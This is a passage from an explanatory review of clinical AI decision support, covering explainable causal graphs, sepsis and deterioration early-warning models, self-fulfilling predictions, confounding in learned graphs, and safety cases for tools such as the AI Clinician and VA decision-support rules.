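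*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first without AI, then with a recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation of what had influenced it. The average difference from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The improvement from the first stage to the last was significant, but the gain from adding the explanation was not. The clinicians saw the same patients at each stage, so practice may have contributed, although at least a week passed between stages.

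He and colleagues then replaced the explanations for ten cases with faulty ones, made by shuffling the factors and their effects. The benefit shrank and in some cases became a loss, with junior clinicians affected most. This is a warning about learned graphs, because it suggests that some clinicians rely on the content of an explanation enough for a false one to harm their decisions. Confidence is a poor safeguard, since the correct explanations made senior clinicians more confident but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

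*Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) reports a study closer to causal discovery. Nine clinicians, three of them medical students, predicted which of 205 ventilated patients would need a breathing tube again after its removal. With the model's predictions and what the paper calls "causal rationales", their accuracy rose from 59.5% to 73.2%, and they took 74% less time. They detected 89.8% of the patients who needed the tube again, up from 82.4%. These figures imply that the share of other patients they wrongly flagged fell from about 58% to about 39%, which accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

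The clinicians received the predictions and the rationales together, so the rationales may have added nothing. The rationales were attributions, which show how much each input contributed to the prediction. Like cDEEP's "controlled direct effects", they describe the model, not the effect of a treatment.

Other studies show why a prediction-only group matters. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans in three stages. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when explanations were added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so anything that made clinicians trust the advice more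 would have appeared to help.

A study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations provides more convincing positive evidence. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. The review also lists this study among three that found over-reliance or a related bias, so the explanations had a drawback too.

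### What to put on the screen

The evidence best supports showing a few edges that bear on the decision, or highlighting them within the full graph. Highlighting lets a doctor still check what surrounds those edges. The evidence comes from lay people, but limited feedback from clinicians is consistent with it. In *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, reviewers assessed graphs of patients' medical histories, which were not causal, and gave the worst feedback on the two longest.

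Whether a diagram or text works better seems to depend on the causal structure. In the 2020 experiments, a diagram was better for a made-up problem with several overlapping causes (81.1% correct versus 69.4% for text), but text was better for a simple chain (78.6% versus 70.2%). A display could offer both. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) watched 24 people use causal graphs alongside written explanations. Participants tended to start with the graph and the numbers, then turn to the text when a direction was unclear or a mechanism unfamiliar.

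In a separate experiment with 240 people, Deng and colleagues compared a direct written description of the arrows to a story with fictional characters. The main analysis found no clear difference in accuracy, although a second analysis favoured the story. Everyone saw a graph, so the experiment can't show whether the graph itself helped.

Clinicians' preferences are a less reliable guide, because an explanation that only confirms a guess may reassure them without improving the decision. Eight experts in *Learning debiased graph representations from the OMOP common data model* preferred a lung cancer graph made by DYNOTEARS to one made from statistical associations, but rated both below a graph people had built from the literature. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff liked explanations that agreed with their experience. One said of the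 top-ranked factor, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

None of these experiments tested whether clinicians choose better treatments when shown a graph learned from health records. None tested an interactive graph like cDEEP's, edges that change over a patient's stay, or marks that show how uncertain each edge is. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see a prediction alone, with a few relevant edges, or with the whole graph. Software would have to select the edges without knowing the right answer, and some edges would have to be false so that researchers could measure how often clinicians act on them.

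## Early warning on the ward, from accuracy to patient outcomes

An early warning system can predict accurately without helping patients. Staff may already know that the patient is ill, ignore the alarm, or have no effective treatment. SepsisFinder, which contains a causal network, has good accuracy in old records, but there is little evidence that it benefits patients. Epic's Deterioration Index has no causal graph, but researchers have studied what happened to patients after hospitals began acting on its alerts.

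### Where SepsisFinder's arrows came from

In *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm*, Valik, Ward and colleagues (2023) tested SepsisFinder on the records of 82,852 admissions to the Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, which included 8,038 episodes of sepsis. SepsisFinder is a causal probabilistic network, also called a Bayesian network. Such a network has arrows from causes to effects and a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes' values.

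SepsisFinder grew out of Treat, a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. Researchers built most of Treat's network by hand, and no algorithm discovered its arrows. *Gradation of the Severity of Sepsis* (Ward, 2016) describes how they combined published research, expert opinion and patient data. The simplest design, with an arrow from sepsis to every symptom, assumes that the symptoms are unrelated among patients with equally severe sepsis. To avoid this assumption, the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations among many measurements. They found four factors, which described 80% of the variation in the data. In the network, sepsis affects these factors, and the factors affect measurements such as albumin and blood pressure.

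At least one factor may correspond to something real. In an analysis that included immune signalling molecules, interleukin 6 was closely tied to the "fever factor", with a loading of 0.91. But factor analysis only summarises correlations, so it can't show that changing a factor would change the measurements below it.

Ward, Møller and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Bacteraemia and of 30-day Mortality Among Patients with Suspected Infection*, merged two later versions of the network and used patient data to adjust many of its probabilities. Valik and colleagues then added a variable for sepsis in the next 48 hours. According to their paper's supplement, they trained only this variable's probability table and left the rest of the network unchanged. "Machine learned" therefore describes some of the probabilities, not the graph.

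Building the graph by hand avoided some of the errors described in earlier sections. SepsisFinder's arrows run from sepsis to its signs, whereas cDEEP treated creatinine as a cause of kidney injury. But SepsisFinder has no variables for drugs. If a beta blocker keeps a septic patient's heart rate normal, that normal rate will lower the probability of sepsis that SepsisFinder calculates.

### How the network updates a patient's risk

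Ward explains the calculation with flu and fever. Suppose 5% of people have flu, and fever occurs in 90% of people with flu and 2% of everyone else. Then

P(fever) = 0.90 · 0.05 + 0.02 · 0.95 = 0.064

P(flu | fever) = 0.90 · 0.05 / 0.064 = 0.70.

The fever multiplies the odds of flu by 45, from 1:19 to 45:19. This multiplier is called a Bayes factor. SepsisFinder can display one for each measurement to show how much that measurement raised or lowered the estimated risk of sepsis.

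A missing value contributes no evidence, and SepsisFinder calculates the risk from the remaining values. This is useful on an ordinary ward. The Karolinska patients had a heart rate reading about twice a day, and the entire dataset contained only 170 lactate results. SepsisFinder recalculates the risk every hour if there is new data, using the latest value of each measurement but giving it less weight as it ages.

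### How early the alarms came

The team trained SepsisFinder on one year of admissions and tested it on 26,550 admissions from the following six months. They compared it with NEWS2, a standard score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and with a set of decision trees trained on the same data. For the last three rows of the table, each system's alarm threshold was set so that it detected 42% of sepsis episodes.

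| Measure | SepsisFinder | Decision trees | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC | 0.189 | 0.239 | 0.149 |
| False alarms per true alarm | 4.1 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Median hours from alarm to onset | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean hours from alarm to onset | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The decision trees, which had no causal structure, matched SepsisFinder's AUROC and raised fewer false alarms, so SepsisFinder's causal network did not make the predictions more accurate. SepsisFinder's alarms did come earlier, and Valik and colleagues argue that this is worth some additional false alarms because sepsis needs prompt treatment.

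The advantage over NEWS2 is less certain, because part of it may come from how each system handled missing values. SepsisFinder could reuse earlier measurements. To reflect how hospitals use NEWS2, the team calculated it only from values recorded at that moment, even if some were missing.

The warning time also depends on how sepsis onset is defined. The main analysis dated onset to when the patient's organ function had worsened enough to meet the criteria. When the team also required signs that doctors suspected an infection, the median warning was two hours for both SepsisFinder and NEWS2, and the means were 6.5 and 6.4 hours.

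The paper's abstract reports that SepsisFinder gave a median warning of 5.5 hours before the first antibiotics, but this was at a much more sensitive threshold than the one in the table. That threshold detected 85% of episodes and produced 9.9 false alarms for every true one. At the table's threshold, the median warning was 3.2 hours, no different from NEWS2, so a doctor using NEWS2 could have started antibiotics about as early.

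The model was weakest for patients who developed sepsis after more than four days in hospital, the group in which a ward alarm has the most time to help. Its AUROC in this group was still 0.935, but at the sensitive threshold only 1.3% of alarms were correct.

Nobody appears to have published a prospective study of SepsisFinder's sepsis alarms since, and cDEEP's results are also retrospective. Treat has better evidence, but for advice on which antibiotic to give rather than for detecting sepsis early. Ward reports a trial that assigned wards at random, in which 73% of patients on wards using Treat received appropriate initial antibiotics, compared with 64% on the other wards.

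Early warning models are often tested for accuracy but not for whether they benefit patients. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a systematic review, found mostly retrospective studies and calls for randomised or quasi-experimental tests of patient benefit. As an intermediate step, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* measured a different model's accuracy on live data just after several American health systems had installed it.

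### The Deterioration Index and deaths at 11 hospitals

Epic's health record system, one of the most widely used in the United States, includes the Deterioration Index. The Hospitalist describes the index as a form of logistic regression that predicts a call to the rapid response team, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. A rapid response team brings critical care staff to a patient's bedside on an ordinary ward.

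RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected the index directly to these teams. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the software uses 31 variables and recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When a patient's score passes 60, the software sends an alert to the team's mobile devices.

Thomas Nahass, an intensive care doctor at the group, and colleagues evaluated the programme in a 2026 paper in *NEJM AI*. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and compared outcomes before and after the programme began. The in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

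The reported 18% reduction is a relative reduction in the odds of death, adjusted for patients' risk. Before adjustment, the odds fell by 24% and mortality fell by 4.5 percentage points. Adjustment therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent improvement in odds, which suggests that the later patients were already at somewhat lower risk. Applying the adjusted figure to the original mortality of 23.1% gives about 19.8%, an absolute reduction of 3.3 points, or roughly one death avoided for every 30 high-risk patients. This would be a large benefit if the programme caused it.

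A before-and-after comparison can't prove this, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it, because staffing, treatments and other safety programmes may have changed over the same period. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the group began validating the index at its main hospital in February 2023, while it was still installing Epic's record system elsewhere. A new record system could affect care in many ways besides the alert.

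The mix of patients counted as "high-risk" may also have changed. Patients enter the study by scoring above 60, and the score depends on what staff record. If nurses began charting more often, they might have caught brief peaks in the scores of patients who were less ill. Suppose 1,000 patients qualified before the programme and 231 died. If more frequent charting added 331 milder cases, of whom 17 died, mortality would fall from 23.1% to 18.6% even if the programme saved no lives. Risk adjustment would correct for this only if it captured how ill the additional patients were.

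Even if the fall in deaths was real, the algorithm may have caused only part of it. The researchers attribute the benefit to the whole programme, including staff training and greater awareness of deterioration. Because the alert only had to bring a specialist to the bedside, it could rely on a correlation.

### Stronger comparisons

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* uses a regression discontinuity design to study the same index on four general medicine units at one hospital. Patients who score just above the alert threshold should closely resemble those just below it, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. The Hospitalist reports that the rate of care escalations, including rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alerts,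 but mortality was no lower.

Rapid response calls rose at RWJBarnabas, and both studies present their result as a success. More calls can mean that staff noticed problems sooner, and fewer can mean that early treatment made a call unnecessary. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of benefit unless researchers also report how patients fared.

The most convincing evidence comes from a randomised trial, reported in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025), of a system that analyses nurses' notes and charting. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units assigned to the system and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. How nurses chart presumably reflects their concern about a patient. This information can cause errors in causal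 discovery, as in the diabetes records, but it is useful for early warning.

### When a successful alert looks wrong

If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 80 of them would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 800. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and early treatment prevents 60 of the 80 cases among flagged patients.

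| | Alerts off | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Alarms followed by deterioration | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Because of the alerts, 60 patients avoid the outcome, but every measure of accuracy gets worse. If treatment had reduced the flagged patients' risk to 2.5%, the same as the unflagged patients' risk, the AUROC would be 0.5 and the model would look useless.

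Ordinary care has the same effect in retrospective studies. Some of SepsisFinder's false alarms may have been patients whose doctors recognised an infection and treated it before any organs failed. Researchers can't distinguish these patients from those who were never in danger by looking at the record alone.

Hospitals can measure a model's accuracy more fairly by running it for some patients without sending its alerts. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a nonrandomised study of 2,740 patients in which the software generated alerts for everyone but sent them for only one group. The unsent alerts show how often patients deteriorate after an alert under usual care. If the groups are otherwise similar, comparing them also shows the effect of sending the alerts.

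### Predictions that make themselves true

An alert can also appear more accurate because of how staff respond to it. The Deterioration Index predicts rapid response calls, among other events, and at RWJBarnabas its alerts went directly to the people who answer those calls. If researchers scored the index against the events it was built to predict, each call prompted by an alert would count as a correct prediction, whether or not the patient was deteriorating.

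The danger is greater when a model predicts death and doctors respond by limiting treatment. Imagine 100 intensive care patients, each with a 40% risk of dying under full treatment. A model with no predictive value labels a random 50 of them as unlikely to survive. Doctors withhold some treatments from this group, and 40 of the 50 die instead of the expected 20. In the other group, 20 of 50 die. The model's AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.71, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was working, even though its use had caused 20 extra deaths.

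Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can harm patients through the decisions it prompts and still distinguish well between those who live and those who die. They also show that good calibration, meaning that predicted risks match observed rates, is not reassuring if it holds both before and after deployment, because it means that using the model has not changed the outcomes it was meant to improve.

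A correct causal graph would not remove the problem, because the harm comes from what doctors do with the prediction. A model would be more useful if it estimated the patient's chance of survival with each available treatment. That requires evidence about treatment effects, which a forecast of death under usual care does not provide.

### How alerts can change a learned graph

Hospitals update their models with recent records, and those records include the effects of earlier alerts. Suppose the 200 flagged patients in the earlier example are the ones with low blood pressure. The table shows what a causal discovery algorithm would find in records from before and after the alerts, depending on how well treatment works.

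| Records | Deterioration with low pressure | Deterioration without it | What the algorithm would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alerts | 40% | 2.5% | Low pressure strongly raises the risk |
| After alerts, partly effective treatment | 10% | 2.5% | Low pressure raises the risk less |
| After alerts, fully effective treatment | 2.5% | 2.5% | No edge |
| After alerts, treatment and closer monitoring | 1% | 2.5% | Low pressure protects |

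Untreated low pressure is equally dangerous in all four rows. The edge is missing because the harm from low pressure and the benefit of the response cancel out, which violates faithfulness. Where low pressure appears protective, the error is the same as in the pneumonia models that rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

Retraining could then undo the benefit. If the hospital sends an alert only when the risk exceeds 20%, a model trained on any of the last three rows would stop flagging patients with low pressure. Those patients would be treated later, and more of them would deteriorate. The next retraining might restore the edge, and the cycle could repeat.

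Alerts can also add edges. Age is one of the inputs to the Deterioration Index, so an older patient may reach the alert threshold when a younger patient with the same vital signs does not. The team visits the older patient and orders more blood tests, and an algorithm may then find an edge from age to the results. The edge is correct in the sense that changing the age in the record would change who gets tested, but it reflects the hospital's software and would disappear at a hospital without the alert.

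Recording each alert and the response to it would help but may not be enough. If the alert goes off every time blood pressure is low, the records contain no patients who had low pressure without an alert to compare with those who had both. Alerts that staff missed could provide such a comparison, but staff may be more likely to overlook an alert for someone who seems well. Records from before the launch avoid the problem but become outdated as treatments change. A hospital could keep collecting unaffected data by withholding a small share of alerts at random, but this would be hard to justify once a trial had shown that the alerts save lives.

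## Assurance before clinical use

Suppose a hospital wants to install cDEEP in its intensive care unit. The display shows an arrow from PEEP, the ventilator pressure, to acute kidney injury. Cheng and colleagues report this arrow and attribute it to higher pressure in the chest, which reduces blood flow to the kidneys. A doctor whose patient has a PEEP of 14 centimetres of water sees the arrow and wonders whether to turn the pressure down.

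Whether that would be wise depends on five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The display matches the model | Software tests on patient records | The model may have learned a false link |
| The edge recurs in new data | A fresh search at hospitals with different ventilator habits | The hospitals may share whatever produced a false link |
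| The edge is causal | Adjustment for doctors' reasons, sensitivity analysis, target trial emulation, ideally a randomised trial | Lower pressure may harm the lungs more than it helps the kidneys |
| Acting on the edge helps patients | A randomised trial that measures the patients' overall outcomes | Staff may use the display differently from the trial's doctors |
| Clinicians use the display as intended | Simulated cases, then monitoring on the ward | Habits may change after the launch |

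A hospital that only wants a warning of kidney injury does not need to identify its causes, but if a display labels positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) a cause, doctors may change that ventilator setting in response.

### Checking the display and repeating the search

Testers can check the display by changing the PEEP entry in a few hundred patient records, rerunning the network and comparing the change in predicted risk with the number shown. The check is worth doing because cDEEP uses a shortcut after an edit, recalculating only the parts of the network that the learned graph connects to the edited variable. The shortcut cuts computing time by 63.1% for arrows into outcomes and 90.5% for arrows among the inputs, but a bug in it could make the display show an effect the model doesn't have.

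External validation has exposed serious problems in software that hospitals were already using. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an independent test in which Epic's widely used sepsis model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Other models do better at new hospitals. *FIRST-ICU* describes a model trained on MIMIC-IV to forecast intensive care treatments. When tested on data from Amsterdam without retraining, its AUROC stayed above 0.90 despite large differences in how doctors prescribe.

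Both tests measured predictions. To test the edge from PEEP to kidney injury, researchers would have to decide what counts as finding the same edge, then run the graph search again on another hospital's data. As with the two Minnesota health systems, similar practices could produce the same false edge twice, so the best choice would be a hospital where PEEP depends more on the habits of the unit than on how sick the patient is.

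### Why sicker patients make pressure look harmful

Cheng and colleagues introduce causal models with the example of insulin, which lowers blood glucose in nearly everyone. In hospital records, insulin can appear to raise glucose, because doctors give the most insulin to patients whose glucose is high. This is confounding by indication, and it also affects PEEP. Doctors use higher pressure when a patient's lungs are failing, and these patients are more likely to develop kidney injury for other reasons, such as sepsis.

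In the invented data below, PEEP has no effect on the kidneys. Half of the 1,000 ventilated patients have severe lung disease, and doctors give high PEEP to 80% of those patients and 20% of the others.

| Lung disease | PEEP | Patients | Kidney injuries | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe | Low | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild | High | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Mild | Low | 400 | 40 | 10% |
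| Everyone | High | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| Everyone | Low | 500 | 80 | 16% |

Kidney injury is more than twice as common with high PEEP, although the pressure makes no difference among patients whose lungs are equally bad. Comparing patients with similar lungs would remove the association, but cDEEP lacks the data to do this well. Its inputs include the oxygen saturation of the blood but not the oxygen concentration that the ventilator delivers. Two patients may both have a saturation of 94%, one on 30% oxygen with a PEEP of 5 and the other on 80% oxygen with a PEEP of 14. The second patient is much sicker, and PEEP is one of the few inputs that would show it. The network is therefore right to use PEEP for prediction, but as a sign of how bad the lungs are rather than as a cause of reduced blood flow to the kidneys.

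Missing values make this worse. Patients who aren't on a ventilator usually have no PEEP reading, so the arrow may partly reflect the difference between patients who need a ventilator and those who don't. Repeating the search on only ventilated patients would remove this explanation.

If PEEP harms the kidneys by reducing their blood flow, as proposed, much of the effect should pass through blood pressure and the pressure in the large veins. cDEEP's "controlled direct effect" holds both fixed, so it would leave out much of that harm.

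### Testing the edge as a causal claim

Researchers with better records could adjust for the delivered oxygen, drugs, fluids and other reasons for choosing a pressure. They could then use sensitivity analysis to find out how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the remaining association. A common measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

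E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1)).

In the invented data, the risk ratio is 34/16, or 2.125, and the E-value is 3.67. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were at least 3.67 times as common in patients with high PEEP and made kidney injury at least 3.67 times as likely. Severe lung disease meets both conditions, with a ratio of 4 for each. If adjustment reduced the risk ratio to 1.3, the E-value would be only 1.92, and a much weaker factor would be enough. The E-value doesn't show whether such a factor exists, but one very likely does in intensive care, because doctors choose the pressure after examining the patient.

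Target trial emulation, which the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, starts by describing the randomised trial that researchers would like to run. They then imitate it as closely as they can with existing records. For PEEP, the plan might look like this:

| Part of the trial | Version for PEEP and kidney injury |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who started ventilation within the past day, have no kidney injury, and could reasonably receive either pressure |
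| Treatments | PEEP of 5 to 8 or of 12 to 15 for 48 hours, unless oxygen falls to a dangerous level |
| Start of follow-up | The hour when a patient qualifies and treatment begins |
| Outcomes | New kidney injury within seven days, and death |
| Analysis | Comparison of the two groups after adjustment for delivered oxygen, blood oxygen, blood pressure, drugs, fluids and earlier creatinine |

A written plan prevents several errors. It excludes patients who already have kidney injury, whereas cDEEP's training data probably include many of them. A fixed starting point avoids the mistake in the COVID-19 study, where patients who survived longer had more time to accumulate a large drug dose. Death has to be counted as an outcome because a patient who dies on the second day can't develop kidney injury on the fifth. Otherwise, a deadly treatment could appear to protect the kidneys.

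The emulation still depends on the record containing the reasons each patient received a particular pressure. If doctors chose high PEEP because of something they saw at the bedside and never wrote down, the two groups will differ in ways that no analysis of the record can correct. Random assignment removes this problem because a patient's condition no longer influences the choice.

### From a causal edge to a useful treatment

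Even a correct edge can lead to a harmful decision. Suppose lowering PEEP prevents three kidney injuries among 100 patients but causes two deaths from lack of oxygen. Lowering it would be a mistake even though the arrow from PEEP to kidney injury is causal. cDEEP's own graph shows a sign of this conflict. It also has an arrow from PEEP to ARDS, which Cheng and colleagues explain by saying that the pressure helps to open the lungs. In the ALVEOLI trial, higher PEEP seemed to help one type of patient and harm another, so a single rule for everyone might also be wrong.

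Researchers could start with existing trials. Cheng and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of studies comparing high and low PEEP, and a randomised trial of a strategy that included higher PEEP. Kidney outcomes from trials like these would be much better evidence about the arrow than another search of hospital records. A trial of the display itself would instead test whether patients do better when their doctors can see the arrow. They may not, since a randomised trial of alerts for acute kidney injury found possible harm in some settings.

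In *Causal Discovery in Sepsis*, Admon and Carlton (2025) discuss a learned graph that suggests a trial. Sriram and colleagues searched for paths from past Epstein-Barr virus infection to death among children with sepsis. One path ran through very high ferritin, a blood protein that rises with inflammation, and an extreme immune reaction called macrophage activation syndrome. Admon and Carlton find this path plausible but warn that the graph depends on the variables available, and that measurements from the start of the illness may miss what matters later. They also want to see the result replicated in other groups of children, because the sample was small.

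When Admon and Carlton wrote, a research network was already comparing the anti-inflammatory drug anakinra with a placebo in children with sepsis and high ferritin. The trial did not select children for past infection with the virus, but Admon and Carlton suggest checking whether the drug works differently in those who had it. Researchers would need the graph only to decide what to look for in the trial, which provides the evidence about treatment.

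A hospital would also have to check how its own staff use the display, since experiments have shown that diagrams and explanations can make decisions worse. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a suitable kind of test, with 24 patient scenarios, including some where the software's doses differed from those doctors had given. For PEEP, some scenarios should include a patient whom a lower pressure would harm. After launch, the hospital could record how often staff change PEEP soon after opening the display, and what happens to the patient's oxygen.

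### Building a safety case

Engineers in many industries collect such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) explain a common way to draw one in *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*. The main goal goes at the top, smaller goals branch off below it, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test result.

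For the imaginary hospital, the main goal might be that the display does not lead staff to choose a harmful PEEP for adults in this unit. A smaller goal would address the hazard of a doctor lowering PEEP in a patient whose lungs need it. The hospital could control this hazard by hiding the arrow whenever a patient needs a lot of oxygen, and the evidence would be a test showing that the arrow disappears in those cases. Writing this down shows that cDEEP can't apply the control, because it doesn't receive the delivered oxygen concentration.

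Jia and colleagues built a safety case around beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Patients who take them before chest surgery should usually continue afterwards, because stopping raises the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. But patients can't swallow tablets after their oesophagus is removed, and some common beta blockers have no injectable form.

The team went through each step of prescribing, dispensing and giving the drug, and asked what would happen if someone skipped the step or did it unnecessarily, too early, too late or incorrectly. They identified five hazards: a missed drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, too little of a drug and too much. For each hazard, they listed possible causes, such as a nurse withholding a dose because of low blood pressure, and ways to catch the error.

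Jia and colleagues then compared the experts' list with hospital data. An algorithm learned a network of six variables, including surgery, beta blockers, low blood pressure, epidural pain relief and atrial fibrillation, from 7,202 hospital stays in MIMIC-III. They warn that the arrows show "only a statistical correlation". They also found that the graph was quite sensitive to one setting of the algorithm, which has no generally accepted value.

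A plausible explanation for a link in the graph can easily be wrong. The team first guessed that the graph linked epidurals to beta blockers because nurses were withholding the drug as a precaution. When they checked the order of events in 141 patients with epidurals, they found that most had no clear need for the drug, since none had both had chest surgery and taken beta blockers beforehand.

The graph also had no edge between epidurals and low blood pressure, although low pressure directly followed the epidural in 88 of the 141 cases. The team used a single blood pressure reading from the morning after surgery, which would have missed many of the drops. The safety case still did not list epidurals as a cause of missed doses, which is hard to justify because a missing edge is weak evidence that a known danger is absent.

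Jia and colleagues' estimate of the drug's benefit has a similar weakness. Among chest surgery patients who had taken beta blockers beforehand, the network estimated the probability of atrial fibrillation at 49% with the drug afterwards and 60% without it. They conclude that the drug helps and that treating nine patients prevents one case. But in their data, low blood pressure reduced the chance of getting the drug from 45% to 24%. If patients with low blood pressure were sicker and more prone to rhythm problems, the drug would look protective even if it did nothing. The team also counted every diagnosis code beginning with 427 as atrial fibrillation, but those codes also include other rhythm disorders and cardiac arrest. Earlier trials and guidelines may well support the drug, but the network's estimate doesn't confirm them.

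### Safety limits for the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Researchers at Imperial College London trained it on 17,083 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III. It sorts each four-hour block of a patient's stay into one of 750 states and uses reinforcement learning to find the actions that lead to the highest total reward. In the original version, the reward depended on whether the patient survived for 90 days.

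In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), a joint project of Imperial and York, Festor, Jia and colleagues examined whether the system's recommendations were safe. Clinical experts defined four hazardous decisions, and the team counted how often doctors had made them. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, both in mmHg.

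| Hazardous decision | When it applies | How often doctors did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | MAP below 55 | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | MAP above 95 | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | MAP 55 or less and CVP 5 or less | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Maximum fluid dose | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid already retained | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

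The AI Clinician made significantly fewer of these decisions than doctors, except for withholding fluid from patients with low MAP and CVP, where the difference could have been due to chance. The team then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, chosen by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079, and the retrained version 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors.

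That is a modest improvement for a safety measure. The retrained model still recommended a hazardous action in almost 2% of cases, because a penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. The definitions of hazardous actions use only recorded values and doses, so the software could block every such recommendation, but someone would then have to decide what it should recommend instead.

The comparison with doctors is also less favourable to the AI than it looks. When more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure get almost no treatment, doctors probably have reasons that the record doesn't show. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less sick on other measures, so doctors may have tolerated the low pressure. Some patients were probably near the end of life. Others may have needed unusual treatment, such as keeping blood pressure high to protect the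 brain after a subarachnoid haemorrhage. An AI can't learn these exceptions from data that don't record them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives another example, in which software recommends more fluid because the record is incomplete, while the doctor can see that the patient is already swollen with it.

Festor and colleagues did not measure whether patients fared better after the decisions they called safe. They describe their approach as "necessary but not sufficient" and call for testing in real clinical settings. Applying their method to PEEP would require experts to define when a lower pressure is dangerous, and testers to check whether the display ever encourages a lower pressure in those cases.

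### What went wrong around the software at Veterans Affairs

Software that works as designed can still contribute to harm because of how people maintain and use it. In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine decision support at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Synensys.

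In STPA, analysts first identify the losses to avoid, such as a patient's death, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each person or system receives. For every action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it too long or too briefly. Finally, they work out why each dangerous case might happen.

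An analyst applying the method to the PEEP display would consider a doctor who lowers the pressure in a patient who needs it, one who leaves it high when it is harming the circulation, one who changes it before a blood oxygen result arrives, and a low setting that stays in place after the patient gets worse. The last could happen if the doctor who lowered the setting has gone home and the display doesn't show the next doctor why it was lowered.

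At the VA, Thomas and colleagues found about 4,000 decision support rules and only three or four people to manage them. Nobody had formal responsibility for checking whether a rule still matched medical guidelines or helped patients. Staff usually learned that a rule was broken when a clinician chose to report it. Detailed logs were available for only 30 days. Around a third of the rules came from the software vendor, and some were several versions out of date.

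One rule automatically updated the patient weight used to calculate drug doses. It was useful on hospital wards, where doctors often forgot to enter the weight. The rule also worked as intended in cancer care, but doctors there wanted to keep the weight fixed during chemotherapy, and an update after an unrelated appointment could make the treatment plan inaccurate.

The analysis relied on interviews, and the team acknowledges that its lists of hazards are incomplete. It doesn't show how many patients these weaknesses harmed. But a learned graph would probably be harder to maintain than a simple rule, because retraining could add or remove arrows without anyone deciding to. Someone at the hospital would have to be responsible for the arrow from PEEP to kidney injury, know which data produced it, and have the authority to remove it.

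### The US test for a medical device

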